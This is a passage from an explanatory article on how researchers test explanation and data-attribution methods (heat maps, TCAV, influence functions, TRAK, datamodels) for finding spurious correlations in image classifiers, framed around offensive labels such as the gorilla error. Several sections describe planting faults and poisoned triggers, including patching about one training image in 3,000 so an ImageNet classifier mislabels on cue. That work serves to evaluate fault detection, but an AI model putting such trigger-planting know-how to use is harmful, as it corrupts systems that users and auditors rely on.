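They tried the method on two widely used classifiers, GoogleNet and Inception V3. As expected, the concept "red" was relevant to the label "fire engine", and "stripes" to "zebra". But the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and a concept based on pictures of one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball". The ping-pong ball result fits Stock and Cisse's observation that their model often gave that label to Asian people dressed in red.

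If many of the pictures that define a racial group also show similar clothes or settings, the direction will partly represent those too, so the test may repeat the confusion it is meant to detect. The score also ignores the size of the effect. It is 0.9 whether the step raises the scores of those 90 pictures a lot or hardly at all.

Kim and colleagues also ran an early test with a planted signal, writing captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions, then tested each network on pictures without captions to learn what it relied on. The networks relied mostly on the picture for cabs, however reliable the captions had been, but sometimes relied on the caption for cucumbers. A model doesn't always use a planted signal, so researchers have to check that it does before they judge an explanation.

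TCAV scores matched these results closely, and heat maps did much worse. Fifty people hired online looked at maps made with SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They got the right answer 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The comparison is a little unfair to heat maps, because the researchers compared TCAV's scores with the truth directly but judged the heat maps by how well people could interpret them.

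### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In their 2020 study, discussed earlier, Adebayo and colleagues planted several kinds of fault. For one, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. The network then distinguished empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

They made heat maps with 15 methods and compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the background. They scored the match by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient ideal map, but that map was weighted by the map of an empty background, which makes a high score easier to get. It is fair to conclude that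 most of the maps showed the planted background, with a good deal of clutter.

To plant another fault, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, so that some dogs were labelled as birds. They compared the heat maps of a mislabelled picture with those from a model trained on the same picture with the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This makes sense, since the animal is the important part of the picture whether the model calls it a dog or a bird. If some of the pictures labelled "gorilla" in the training data for Google's classifier had shown people, heat maps would probably not have revealed it.

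The team also replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top. Some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, still produced almost the same maps, so their maps can't show what those upper layers have learned.

Finally, 54 people played quality testers for an imaginary company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, the predicted breeds and heat maps, and said whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

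| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, the faulty backgrounds did not change the median. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly, although heat maps are poor at revealing that fault. Their main reason was that the model predicted the wrong breeds. Similarly, someone who finds a friend's photograph labelled "gorilla" can tell from the label alone that the model is wrong, so a heat map is useful only if it helps explain why.

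### Tags, stripes and blur

The researchers knew to look at the background because they had put it there. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each case they planted one of three signals (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) and paired it with a single label.

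To check that a signal had taken, they added it to pictures that the model had given other labels, and counted how many switched to the planted label. They called a model faulty if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did. They then compared heat maps in three ways:

- **Known signal:** On pictures with the tag, does the faulty model's map mark the tag and little else?
- **Cause for concern:** On pictures without the tag, how similar are the maps of the faulty and the normal model? If they are very similar, a user who has only such pictures gets no warning.
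- **False alarm:** On pictures with the tag, how similar are the maps of the normal and the faulty model? If they are very similar, a user may blame the tag when the model ignores it.

The false alarms were a serious problem. This table gives the similarity between each method's maps and an ideal map that marks only the tag:

| | Hands, faulty model | Hands, normal model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, normal model |
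|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they marked it almost as much when the model did not. On the dog pictures, the gradient map matched the tag better for the normal model. Tags may stand out just because they have sharp edges. Guided Backpropagation got the highest scores for the faulty models, but it is also one of the methods whose maps barely changed when the model's weights were randomized.

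The figures for cause for concern are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods, the maps of faulty and normal models had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 on pictures without the tag. That is weak by the study's own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still concluded that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. That is reasonable, because a user normally has one model and nothing to compare it with, and the maps of two normal models with different random starting weights might differ just as much. But the study would have been stronger if it had compared normal models with each other. None of the heat maps dealt reliably with blur.

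TCAV did better when the researchers gave it the right concept. It picked out the models that relied on the tag or the stripes and raised few false alarms, although it failed on blur. When they tested only medical concepts, as a doctor unaware of the tag would, the faulty models looked like the normal ones.

The study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some were told about possible spurious signals and others were not. They rated models on the same scale from 1 to 5, again with dog breeds:

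| Shown with the predictions | Normal, not told | Faulty, not told | Normal, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing else | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that had both TCAV and the warning rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. This is the study's main result, but TCAV's advantage looks modest. With or without the warning, TCAV participants rated the faulty model one point below the normal one. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, which moved the faulty model from "unsure" to "no".

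### Skin tone as a suspected cause

Skin tone seems to be a favourable case for these methods because it is visible and investigators already suspect it. Adebayo and colleagues list it among the cues that image models easily pick up. When a signal is known and visible, they recommend computing heat maps on pictures that contain it, for the label associated with it. For the gorilla error, that means computing heat maps for the "gorilla" score on pictures of dark-skinned people, even when "person" came first.

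But skin colour is harder to isolate than a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, because the pixels that show skin colour also show the nose, the mouth and the lighting. A heat map that marked the face would fit any explanation involving the face, though it could still help to rule out the background. If the map instead marked the microphone stand, and hiding the stand removed the label, skin colour would be a much less likely cause.

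An investigator can use a concept test to check whether skin tone affects a label, but the result depends on the pictures used to define skin tone. Portraits of African and European politicians, for example, differ in much more than skin. Pairs of pictures that differ only in skin colour, like the ones Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to generate, would be much better. The investigator should also run the test on pictures of people, rather than the pictures of gorillas that the usual procedure would use, and should measure the gap between the two labels' scores, because that gap decides which label the classifier gives.

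The planted signals were also far stronger than skin colour seems to be. Darkening pictures of lighter-skinned women caused IBM's gender classifier to make new errors on fewer than 1% of them, so the classifier would count as normal by the thresholds of Adebayo and colleagues. These studies didn't test whether any explanation method can find a signal that weak.

### Information that people cannot see

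Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to the 2022 study in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that explanations may contain evidence of a fault even if people don't notice it. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models, each from different starting weights. They then trained another classifier to predict from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty or a normal model. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from 60 models not used in its training, where guessing would get 50%.

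The pictures were simple, computer-drawn shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise.

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier detected the fault from heat maps at least 98% of the time, even for pictures that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated label. A person would see nothing suspicious in those maps. The experiment also supplies the comparison missing from the 2022 study. The normal models all started from different weights, so the classifier can't have succeeded just by noticing that two models differ.

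The paper's subtitle is too generous in saying that some explanations may be effective for detecting "unknown" spurious correlations. The classifier had learned from the explanations of 70 models with exactly the fault in question. Whoever trained it knew the signal well enough to plant it and had a clean version of the data. An investigator with that knowledge and data could simply compare the models' labels on altered pictures. The result would be more useful if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could also recognise models that rely on something else, such as skin colour.

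### Do the marked pixels matter to the model?

Researchers can also check a heat map without planting a fault, by deleting the pixels it marks as important and measuring how far the label's score falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows why this can go wrong. In one example, using a model that looks for security holes in computer code, deleting the 20% of words that a gradient method marked as most important lowered the score by 72%. Integrated Gradients gave the same result, but deleting 20% of words at random lowered the score by 88%. Inputs with parts deleted are unlike anything the model has learned from, so its score can fall sharply for reasons that have little to do with which parts are missing.

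He and colleagues used planted faults again, in a better test. They trained a model to give a certain label whenever a small pattern appeared in the picture, and saved copies of the model as it learned. A good heat map should mark the pattern more strongly as the model comes to rely on it. In one example, the correlation between the map's marking of the pattern and the model's reliance on it was 0.98 for the simple gradient and 0.61 for LIME, a method that hides parts of the picture at random. On this kind of test, some methods that had seemed useless on complex pictures, such as Integrated Gradients, worked fairly well. But the score measures whether a map follows a known pattern, not whether someone who has never seen the pattern would spot it.

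### Twelve planted triggers in an ImageNet classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the problem to a large number of people. They planted twelve triggers in a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 contest categories. Some were small patches, such as a green star that made the model label a wallet "orangutan". Some were textures, such as a wood grain that made it label a ladle "capuchin monkey". Others were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which might make the model label any picture containing one "cicada".

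For each patch, the researchers altered only one training picture in 3,000, or about 430 of ImageNet's 1.28 million. The patches worked at least 92% of the time, and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points after they had planted all twelve triggers. The triggers that were ordinary objects worked 31% to 43% of the time and are probably the most like real faults.

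The researchers first tested 16 heat-map methods on pictures containing a patch and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. Most methods did little or no better than a simple program that marks edges, which supports the suspicion about the sharp-edged hospital tags.

A heat map also needs a picture with the trigger in it, and someone looking for an unknown fault may not have one. Casper and colleagues therefore tested nine methods that create pictures from scratch to provoke a given label. If pictures made to provoke "cicada" contain something like a fork, a person may guess that a fork is the trigger. A thousand people looked at such pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. No single method led to more than 50% correct answers on average, and none worked for the textures. Showing people pictures from all nine methods together worked slightly better than the best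 single method, though the difference could be chance.

Getting half the answers right is well above the one in eight expected from guessing, so these methods do reveal something. But someone investigating a real fault doesn't get a list of eight options that includes the right answer. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong, which would make them easier to find than real faults. They also found that pictures made to activate individual neurons inside the network helped less than pictures made to activate the label itself. This is another reason to be cautious about the neuron in CLIP that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

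### Heat maps for wrong predictions

Most tests of heat maps use pictures that the model labels correctly. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, also made maps for mistakes, using 2,000 mislabelled ImageNet pictures for each of three classifiers. They divided each picture into 50 regions and ranked the regions twice, once by how much they supported the wrong label the model had chosen and once by how much they supported the correct label. For the gorilla error, the two maps would show which parts of the picture support "gorilla" and which support "person".

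The usual way to rank regions is a greedy search. It adds the region that supports the label most, then tries all the remaining regions to find the next one, and so on. PhaseWin saves time by setting aside unpromising regions. The researchers scored each ranking by revealing the regions in order and averaging the label's probability along the way:

| CLIP ViT-L/14, mislabelled pictures | Wrong label | Correct label | Model runs per picture |
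|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.09 | Not reported |
| Greedy search | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1,756 |
| PhaseWin | 0.64 | 0.43 | 1,027–1,046 |

In the column for the correct label, the probability with PhaseWin's ranking reached about 0.65 on average by the time half of the picture was visible, although the model had got the whole picture wrong. So in many cases the picture contained evidence for the right answer, and covering up other parts raised the correct label's probability.

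It is unclear how much we can learn from this about the cause of the mistakes. For almost any label, a search through a thousand partly hidden versions of a picture may find one that happens to favour it. Such pictures are also as unnatural as the damaged inputs that worried He and colleagues. The search methods have an advantage too, because they choose regions by nearly the same measure used to score them. Gu and colleagues did not plant any faults, so the scores can't show whether the maps point to the real reason for an error. A useful control would be to run the same search for a third label that is plainly wrong, such as "teapot", and see how high its probability goes.

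### Automated agents that run the experiments

All of these methods still need a person to look at the result and think of an explanation. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) gives that job to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent, called SAIA, receives an image model and a label such as "teacher". It guesses what the image model relies on, generates or edits pictures to test the guess, reads the scores, and revises the guess. Once it settles on an answer, such as "classrooms", a separate copy of Claude checks it by writing descriptions of teachers with and without classrooms, which an image generator turns into pictures. If the two sets don't get clearly different scores, the agent starts again. It usually finishes after two to four rounds.

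AlgorithmWatch used this method on the thermometer, but an agent could repeat the overlay test on hundreds of hands. The test requires only the model's scores, not its parameters.

To grade the agent's answers, the researchers built 130 object detectors with 18 types of known weakness. Each is an ordinary detector attached to a second program that lowers its score when a chosen attribute is missing, so the weakness was not trained into the model. One detector, for example, gives aprons a full score only when women wear them. The planted attributes included age and gender but not skin tone.

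Li and colleagues measured how well the agent's answer predicted whether new generated pictures would get high or low scores. On this measure, the agent beat three rivals that don't revise their conclusions, including a group of ten agents working separately. They also showed GPT-4 the true description and had it choose the closer of two answers. For strong weaknesses, it chose the agent's answer about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. That lead is small, but language models have improved a great deal since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an agent built on a current one would probably do better.

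The agent had more trouble with detectors whose weakness ran against a stereotype, such as an apron detector that scores men higher. The researchers suspect that Claude's own associations limit the guesses it makes. When investigating offensive labels, an agent might therefore test skin colour early, which is useful, but then stop looking too soon. It may also mistake an effect of lighting for an effect of skin colour if the image generator tends to put dark-skinned people in darker rooms.

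Ten more detectors had two weaknesses each. When a detector needed both attributes at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach, the agent found both in four cases out of five. When either attribute was enough, the agent found both in only one case out of five, probably because it stopped after the first. The gorilla tag may likewise have needed dark skin and poor light together, or several unrelated things may each have been enough.

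On models without planted faults, the agent reported that CLIP relies on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, and that YOLOv8, a detector trained for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. The scores on new generated pictures supported both findings. If such an agent found that dark hands raise the score for "gun", that would be much better evidence than one pair of photographs. An investigator would still need the training data to find out how the model learned this.

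## Tracing a wrong label to training images

To find out which training images taught a classifier to link dark hands with the label "gun", its maker could try data attribution, which estimates how much each training image contributed to a given prediction. Researchers usually define the contribution of a set of images as how the prediction would change if someone removed them and trained the model again.

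With enough computing power, one could test whether certain images caused a wrong label by retraining the classifier without them. Testing one suspected group takes one new training run, or preferably several. If no group is suspected, leaving out each image in ImageNet's contest collection in turn would take 1.28 million runs. Images can also matter in combination, and 20 images have over a million possible subsets. Even testing 100 suspected groups would occupy 512 processors for eleven months at the largest scale of the DataComp contest.

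### Estimating a removal with calculus

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. An influence function starts from the finished model and estimates how far its parameters would move if one image dropped out of the training data. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all *n* images. At that lowest point, the slope of the average loss is zero in every direction.
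2. Removing an image takes its share of the loss, 1/*n*, out of the average. At the old parameters, the slope is then no longer zero.
3. The parameters have to move until the slope is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes along the way. Where the loss curves sharply, a short move is enough.
4. Dividing the slope by the curvature therefore gives the size of the move:

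estimated shift = (1/*n*) × gradient of the removed image's loss ÷ curvature

5. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the test picture's loss gives the estimated change in that loss.

A tiny example shows how well this works. Suppose the whole model is one number, *m*, which it predicts for everything. The training data are 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the loss for each is the squared error, (*m* − *y*)². The lowest average loss is at the mean, so *m* is 2.5. To estimate the effect of dropping the 10, take the gradient of its loss, 2 × (2.5 − 10) = −15, and the curvature, which is 2:

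estimated shift = (1/4) × (−15) ÷ 2 = −1.875

Retraining on 0, 0 and 0 would give a mean of 0, so the true shift is −2.5. The estimate is in the right direction but a quarter too small, because it uses the curvature for four examples when only three are left.

With a million examples, this error is negligible when one example is removed, but it grows as more are removed together. In this model, the estimate for removing half of the data is only half of the true shift. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) warn of the same problem in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* and add a correction, which made the estimates for groups more accurate in linear models.

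In a real network, the curvature is a table with a row and a column for every parameter. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, has 25.5 million parameters, so its table would have about 650 trillion entries. Koh and Liang approximate the division by repeatedly multiplying the table with a single row of numbers, which a computer can do without storing the table. After doing this once for a test picture, they can score every training image with fairly little computation.

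On handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple linear classifier. For a neural network with only 2,616 parameters, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.86 among the 100 most influential images. To test whether the method could help find wrong labels, they flipped 10% of the labels in a collection of emails and simulated a person checking them. Checking the most influential emails first uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first. If some of the pictures labelled "gorilla" in Google's training data showed people, this kind of search might have found them.

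### Whether the estimates hold in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it, but neither is generally true of deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compares the estimates with real retraining on two collections of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). The table gives the rank correlation between the two for the test picture with the highest loss, from the smallest network to the deepest. A value of 1 means that the estimates rank the training images exactly as retraining does.

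| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

These networks used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Without it, the correlation for the small network on MNIST fell to 0.35, although the correlations for some CIFAR-10 networks rose. On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test pictures the team tried.

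The ImageNet result is hard to interpret because the retraining was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes through all of its training images, the loss on one test picture fell by 0.679. Removing one image out of 1.2 million probably has a far smaller effect, so even perfect estimates would correlate poorly with such noisy measurements. The team suggests measuring the effect of removing groups of images instead.

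Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are accurate, but for a different experiment. They split the gap between estimate and retraining into five parts:

- **Starting point:** Retraining starts from random weights, while the estimate describes a small move away from the finished parameters.
- **Damping:** The practical formula adds a term that makes the division possible, and this term in effect holds the parameters close to their old values.
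- **Unfinished training:** If training stopped early, retraining changes the model partly by training it for longer.
- **Straight-line approximation:** The formula treats a curved path as straight.
- **Approximate arithmetic:** The repeated multiplications do not give the exact answer.

The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training caused most of the gap. In most networks, the errors from the two approximations were at least ten times smaller. So an influence function estimates well what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit one image less well, while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to what they were. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this new target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents it as an answer to the poor performance of the original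 version. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause of the fragility still unclear and re-examined the experiments and measures that researchers use to validate the estimates.

The reply from Bae and colleagues is only partly convincing. The adjusted experiment is good enough for finding mislabelled images. It is less useful for diagnosing a wrong label, because a maker who deletes bad images will normally train a new model from scratch, and the estimates are often poor predictions of how the new model will behave.

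### How many images hold up one label

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) did the retraining on a small scale, using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten categories. They trained 300,000 small networks, each on a different random half of the pictures. They report that training one network takes 17 seconds on one processor, so training them all takes about a week on a machine with eight. For each test picture, they recorded every network's margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so the margin is positive when the network is right.

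They then searched for one weight per training image that would predict the margin by simple addition:

predicted margin = constant + sum of the weights of the images used in training

The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on relatively few training images. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) calls the sum a surrogate, a simple function that stands in for training a new model. The sum was surprisingly accurate, given how complicated training is. When the team removed chosen sets of 10 to 1,280 images, the predicted and actual changes in the margin had a correlation of 0.96.

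The weights can also identify training images whose removal would make a correct label wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin is 1.5 when a network learns from all the images, and that the 40 largest weights add up to 1.6. Removing those 40 images should lower the margin to −0.1, so the label should change. Ilyas and colleagues did this for 300 test pictures and confirmed over 90% of the results by retraining. Removing fewer than 40 images was enough for a fifth of the pictures, and removing 250 or fewer, at most 0.5% of the training data, was enough for about half (the paper's introduction gives fewer than 200). Smaller sets may exist, since the method doesn't try every combination.

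A person could look through 40 images and perhaps notice what they have in common, but for the other half of the pictures, even 250 carefully chosen images were not enough. If 200 images contribute equally to a label, the top ten account for only 5% of the effect, and removing any one of them changes almost nothing. The cause is then whatever the 200 images share rather than any single image, and someone still has to work out what that is.

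These removals made correct labels wrong, but a classifier's maker wants to correct wrong labels, which could require removing quite a different number of images. The study comes closest to showing how an error originates in another version of the experiment, where the team mislabelled training images instead of removing them. For half of the test pictures, mislabelling 35 images, only 0.07% of the collection, was enough to make the classifier's label wrong. However, the team picked the images whose mislabelling would do the most damage, and accidental mistakes would seldom fall on such influential images.

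Nobody could train 300,000 copies of CLIP. According to the subtitle of *Small-to-Large Generalization*, training data influences models consistently across scale, so one might retrain small models instead and apply the results to a large one. This needs checking for insulting labels first, because extra LAION data had opposite effects on how often small and large models labeled Black men "criminal".

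### Similar results with fewer models

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, wanted the accuracy of datamodels without the thousands of training runs. Their method has five steps:

1. Treat the model's output as if it changed in a straight line when the parameters change. Each picture then has a gradient, a list of how much each parameter affects the output for that picture.
2. Multiply these lists by a table of random numbers, which shortens them from millions of numbers to a few thousand while nearly preserving how similar any two of them are.
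3. Apply a standard formula for the effect of removing one example from a simple classifier (logistic regression).
4. Average the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Set the smallest scores to zero.

A training image gets a high score if its shortened gradient resembles the test picture's and the model fits the image badly. The formula multiplies the similarity by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the image's own label. An image whose label gets 99% has a factor of 0.01. An equally similar image whose label gets only 10%, perhaps because the label is wrong, has a factor of 0.90 and scores 90 times as high.

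TRAK predicted the effects of changing the data about as well as datamodels did, with less than a hundredth of the computing. To test its predictions, Park and colleagues chose 100 random halves of the training data, trained five networks on each, and checked how well TRAK had predicted the ranking of the results. On CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation was 0.355 with 100 models and 0.329 with saved copies from five training runs. Older methods did much worse, but with a correlation of 0.355, TRAK's predictions for any particular photograph can still be far off.

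Checking a method this way takes 500 training runs, so researchers seldom do it for large models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a half as many runs, which would still be 100 to 250, by estimating how much the results vary between runs on the same data.

In the experiment closest to tracing an offensive label, Park and colleagues trained small CLIP-type models on captioned photographs from the MS COCO dataset. For each of 100 photograph-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples that TRAK ranked highest (less than 0.5% of the data) and trained again, averaging over ten runs. The cosine similarity between photograph and caption fell by 0.36 on average. It fell by only 0.11 when they instead removed the 400 examples most similar to the pair according to CLIP's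 own embeddings. The same test could show which examples produced an offensive label if it used a photograph of a person and replaced the caption with the text "gorilla".

Looking for training pictures that resemble the mislabelled one is therefore a poor way to find the cause. Searching for the offensive word may be no better. The same team applied TRAK to a language model that had learned facts from short texts. Removing the texts that stated a fact lowered the model's accuracy on such facts by 12%, while removing the texts that TRAK picked lowered it by 34%. The model may have learned the facts by combining several texts, or from sentences with a similar structure. SteerViT likewise linked crime words to Black people, although its training phrases did not include the word "criminal".

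### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model, but developers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. One group of methods uses these checkpoints to add up each training image's effect on the loss for the test picture. When a training step uses an image, it changes the parameters to lower that image's loss. The image helped if this change also lowers the loss on the test picture, and did harm if the change raises it.

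Later training steps can undo part of the shift caused by an earlier one, so the more careful methods also track how much of each shift remains. In the model that predicts a mean, with a learning rate (step size) of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the shift by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. After ten later steps, about 11% of it is left.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined where these methods go wrong. One large source of error is simple: the formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models use an optimizer called AdamW, which remembers earlier gradients and adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The team derived a formula for AdamW and compared both with the truth. These are the rank correlations for a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits:

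| Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

Most of the remaining error came from treating each training step's effect as linear. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining, so the estimates are least reliable for images the model saw early in a long run. Rounding errors and other hardware effects were small.

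The ground truth in this comparison is also narrow, because Deng and colleagues left an image out of only one training step and kept the rest of the run the same. In ordinary training, a model sees each image many times, and deleting an image removes it from every pass.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tests SPELL, a method that replays the training run, against networks retrained without a random 1% or 5% of CIFAR-10. SPELL beat the other methods that were practical to compute, as long as the number of replays was at least a fifth of the number of test pictures. Because more test pictures require more replays, SPELL is better suited to explaining a few bad labels than to auditing a whole product.

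### A sheep labelled as a dog

A list of influential training images doesn't show what about them mattered. In the earlier test with dog breeds, people who saw such lists rated faulty and normal models the same. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) therefore combines the list with a heat map, drawn on the training image rather than the test image.

Their classifier had learned from ImageNet first and then from a collection with 20 categories, including sheep, dogs and cows. It labelled one photograph of a sheep "dog". To find out why, they took these steps:

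1. For the sheep photograph with its correct label, compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Do the same for every training image.
3. Compare the gradients by cosine similarity. A strongly negative value means that training a little more on that image would make the sheep photograph harder to label correctly.
4. For the most harmful images, compute how the similarity changes with each pixel, and draw that as a heat map.

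The most harmful image showed a dalmatian, which looked rather like the sheep. The next most harmful showed a dog and a sheep, and the heat map marked the dog.

This explanation is plausible, but Bacha and George did not confirm it by removing the two images and training again. The datamodels experiments suggest that removing two images would seldom be enough to change the label. The ranking also covered only the second collection, and the confusion may have started in ImageNet, whose contest categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, including dalmatians. Bacha and George tested the heat maps on CIFAR-10 by keeping only the top 20% of a helpful image's pixels and training for one more step. This lowered the loss on the test picture by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08. The marked pixels therefore affect the next training step, but this is weaker evidence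 about how the original error arose.

They also introduced a fault that ordinary heat maps can't reveal. They put a red square in the corner of every training picture of a sheep, but not in those of cows. The model came to rely on the square, and often labelled sheep without it "cow". An ordinary heat map of such a test picture marked the sheep, since there was no square to mark. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and the heat maps of those images marked the square. Something similar could happen with skin colour. If a classifier had learned to treat light skin as a sign of "person", a heat map of a dark-skinned person's photograph wouldn't show this, but heat maps of the most influential training images might.

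*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that answer questions about pictures. Its method, MOSAIC, uses a sparse autoencoder to divide each training example's influence among features, then links each feature to a phrase and a region of the image. For the thermometer, it might show whether a training picture raised the score for "gun" through the hand or the grip.

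The features the method picks out do affect the model's answers. In one test on Google's Gemma model, switching off the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of the answers, while switching off the 256 most active ones changed 8.3%. The rankings of training examples are harder to trust. When the team removed the picture from a question, the order of the influential examples nearly reversed, with rank correlations between −0.56 and −0.80, while the order of the features stayed roughly the same. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the picture determines which examples matter, but the reversal needs further explanation because two unrelated rankings would have a correlation near zero. The paper also compares just one right answer with one wrong answer, whose influential examples concentrated on a conspicuous but misleading part of the scene. Yao and colleagues list stronger comparisons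 with retraining as future work.

### What an investigator needs

| Method | Data | Model | New training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, gradient similarity | Training images and labels | Final parameters | None |
| TRAK | Training images and labels | Several trained models, or checkpoints | None if these exist |
| Following the run | Training images in the order of use | Checkpoints and a record of the training settings | None |
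| Datamodels | Training images and labels | Only the training code | Thousands or more |

AlgorithmWatch could not have used any of these methods on Google's service. For CLIP, outsiders can compute gradients only for images they find elsewhere, not for the images OpenAI trained it on.

For the models trained on LAION, an outsider could rank the training image-caption pairs by their influence on how strongly a model matches a given portrait with the word "criminal". Computing the gradients would take roughly as much work as one of the 32 or so passes that the large model made through LAION-400M. Even repeated for several models or checkpoints, this would take far less computation than retraining. It could also find influential captions that contain no crime word, which would be missed by counting how often groups of people appear with crime words.

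### When the cause is a missing photograph

All of these methods rank images in the training data, so they can't list images that are missing from it. Yet the usual explanation for the gorilla label is that the training data included too few photographs of Black people.

Suppose the model that predicts a mean should predict 5, because half of the real cases are 0 and half are 10, but two of the 10s are missing from its training data. It learns from 0, 0, 0 and 10, so it predicts 2.5. The influence formula estimates that dropping any one zero would raise the prediction by about 0.6, so it identifies the three zeros as the harmful examples. Yet every zero is correct, and deleting all three would raise the prediction to 10, which is 5 too high.

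Koh and Liang ran a realistic version with hospital records. Their data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had returned to hospital soon after leaving. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the other 21, which left 4 children, 3 of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. For one of these errors, the influence ranking put the 4 remaining children at the top, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. This was a useful clue because it might have led someone to count the children and find only 4. But those 4 records were accurate, and the error came from the 20 missing records. If the researchers had deleted all 24, the ranking would have contained no children under ten.

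For Alciné's concert photographs, a ranking of training images might well have begun with correctly labelled photographs of gorillas. Removing them all and retraining would certainly have stopped the classifier from learning the label. This explanation would therefore pass the removal test, but it reveals no more about the cause than Google's block on the word does.

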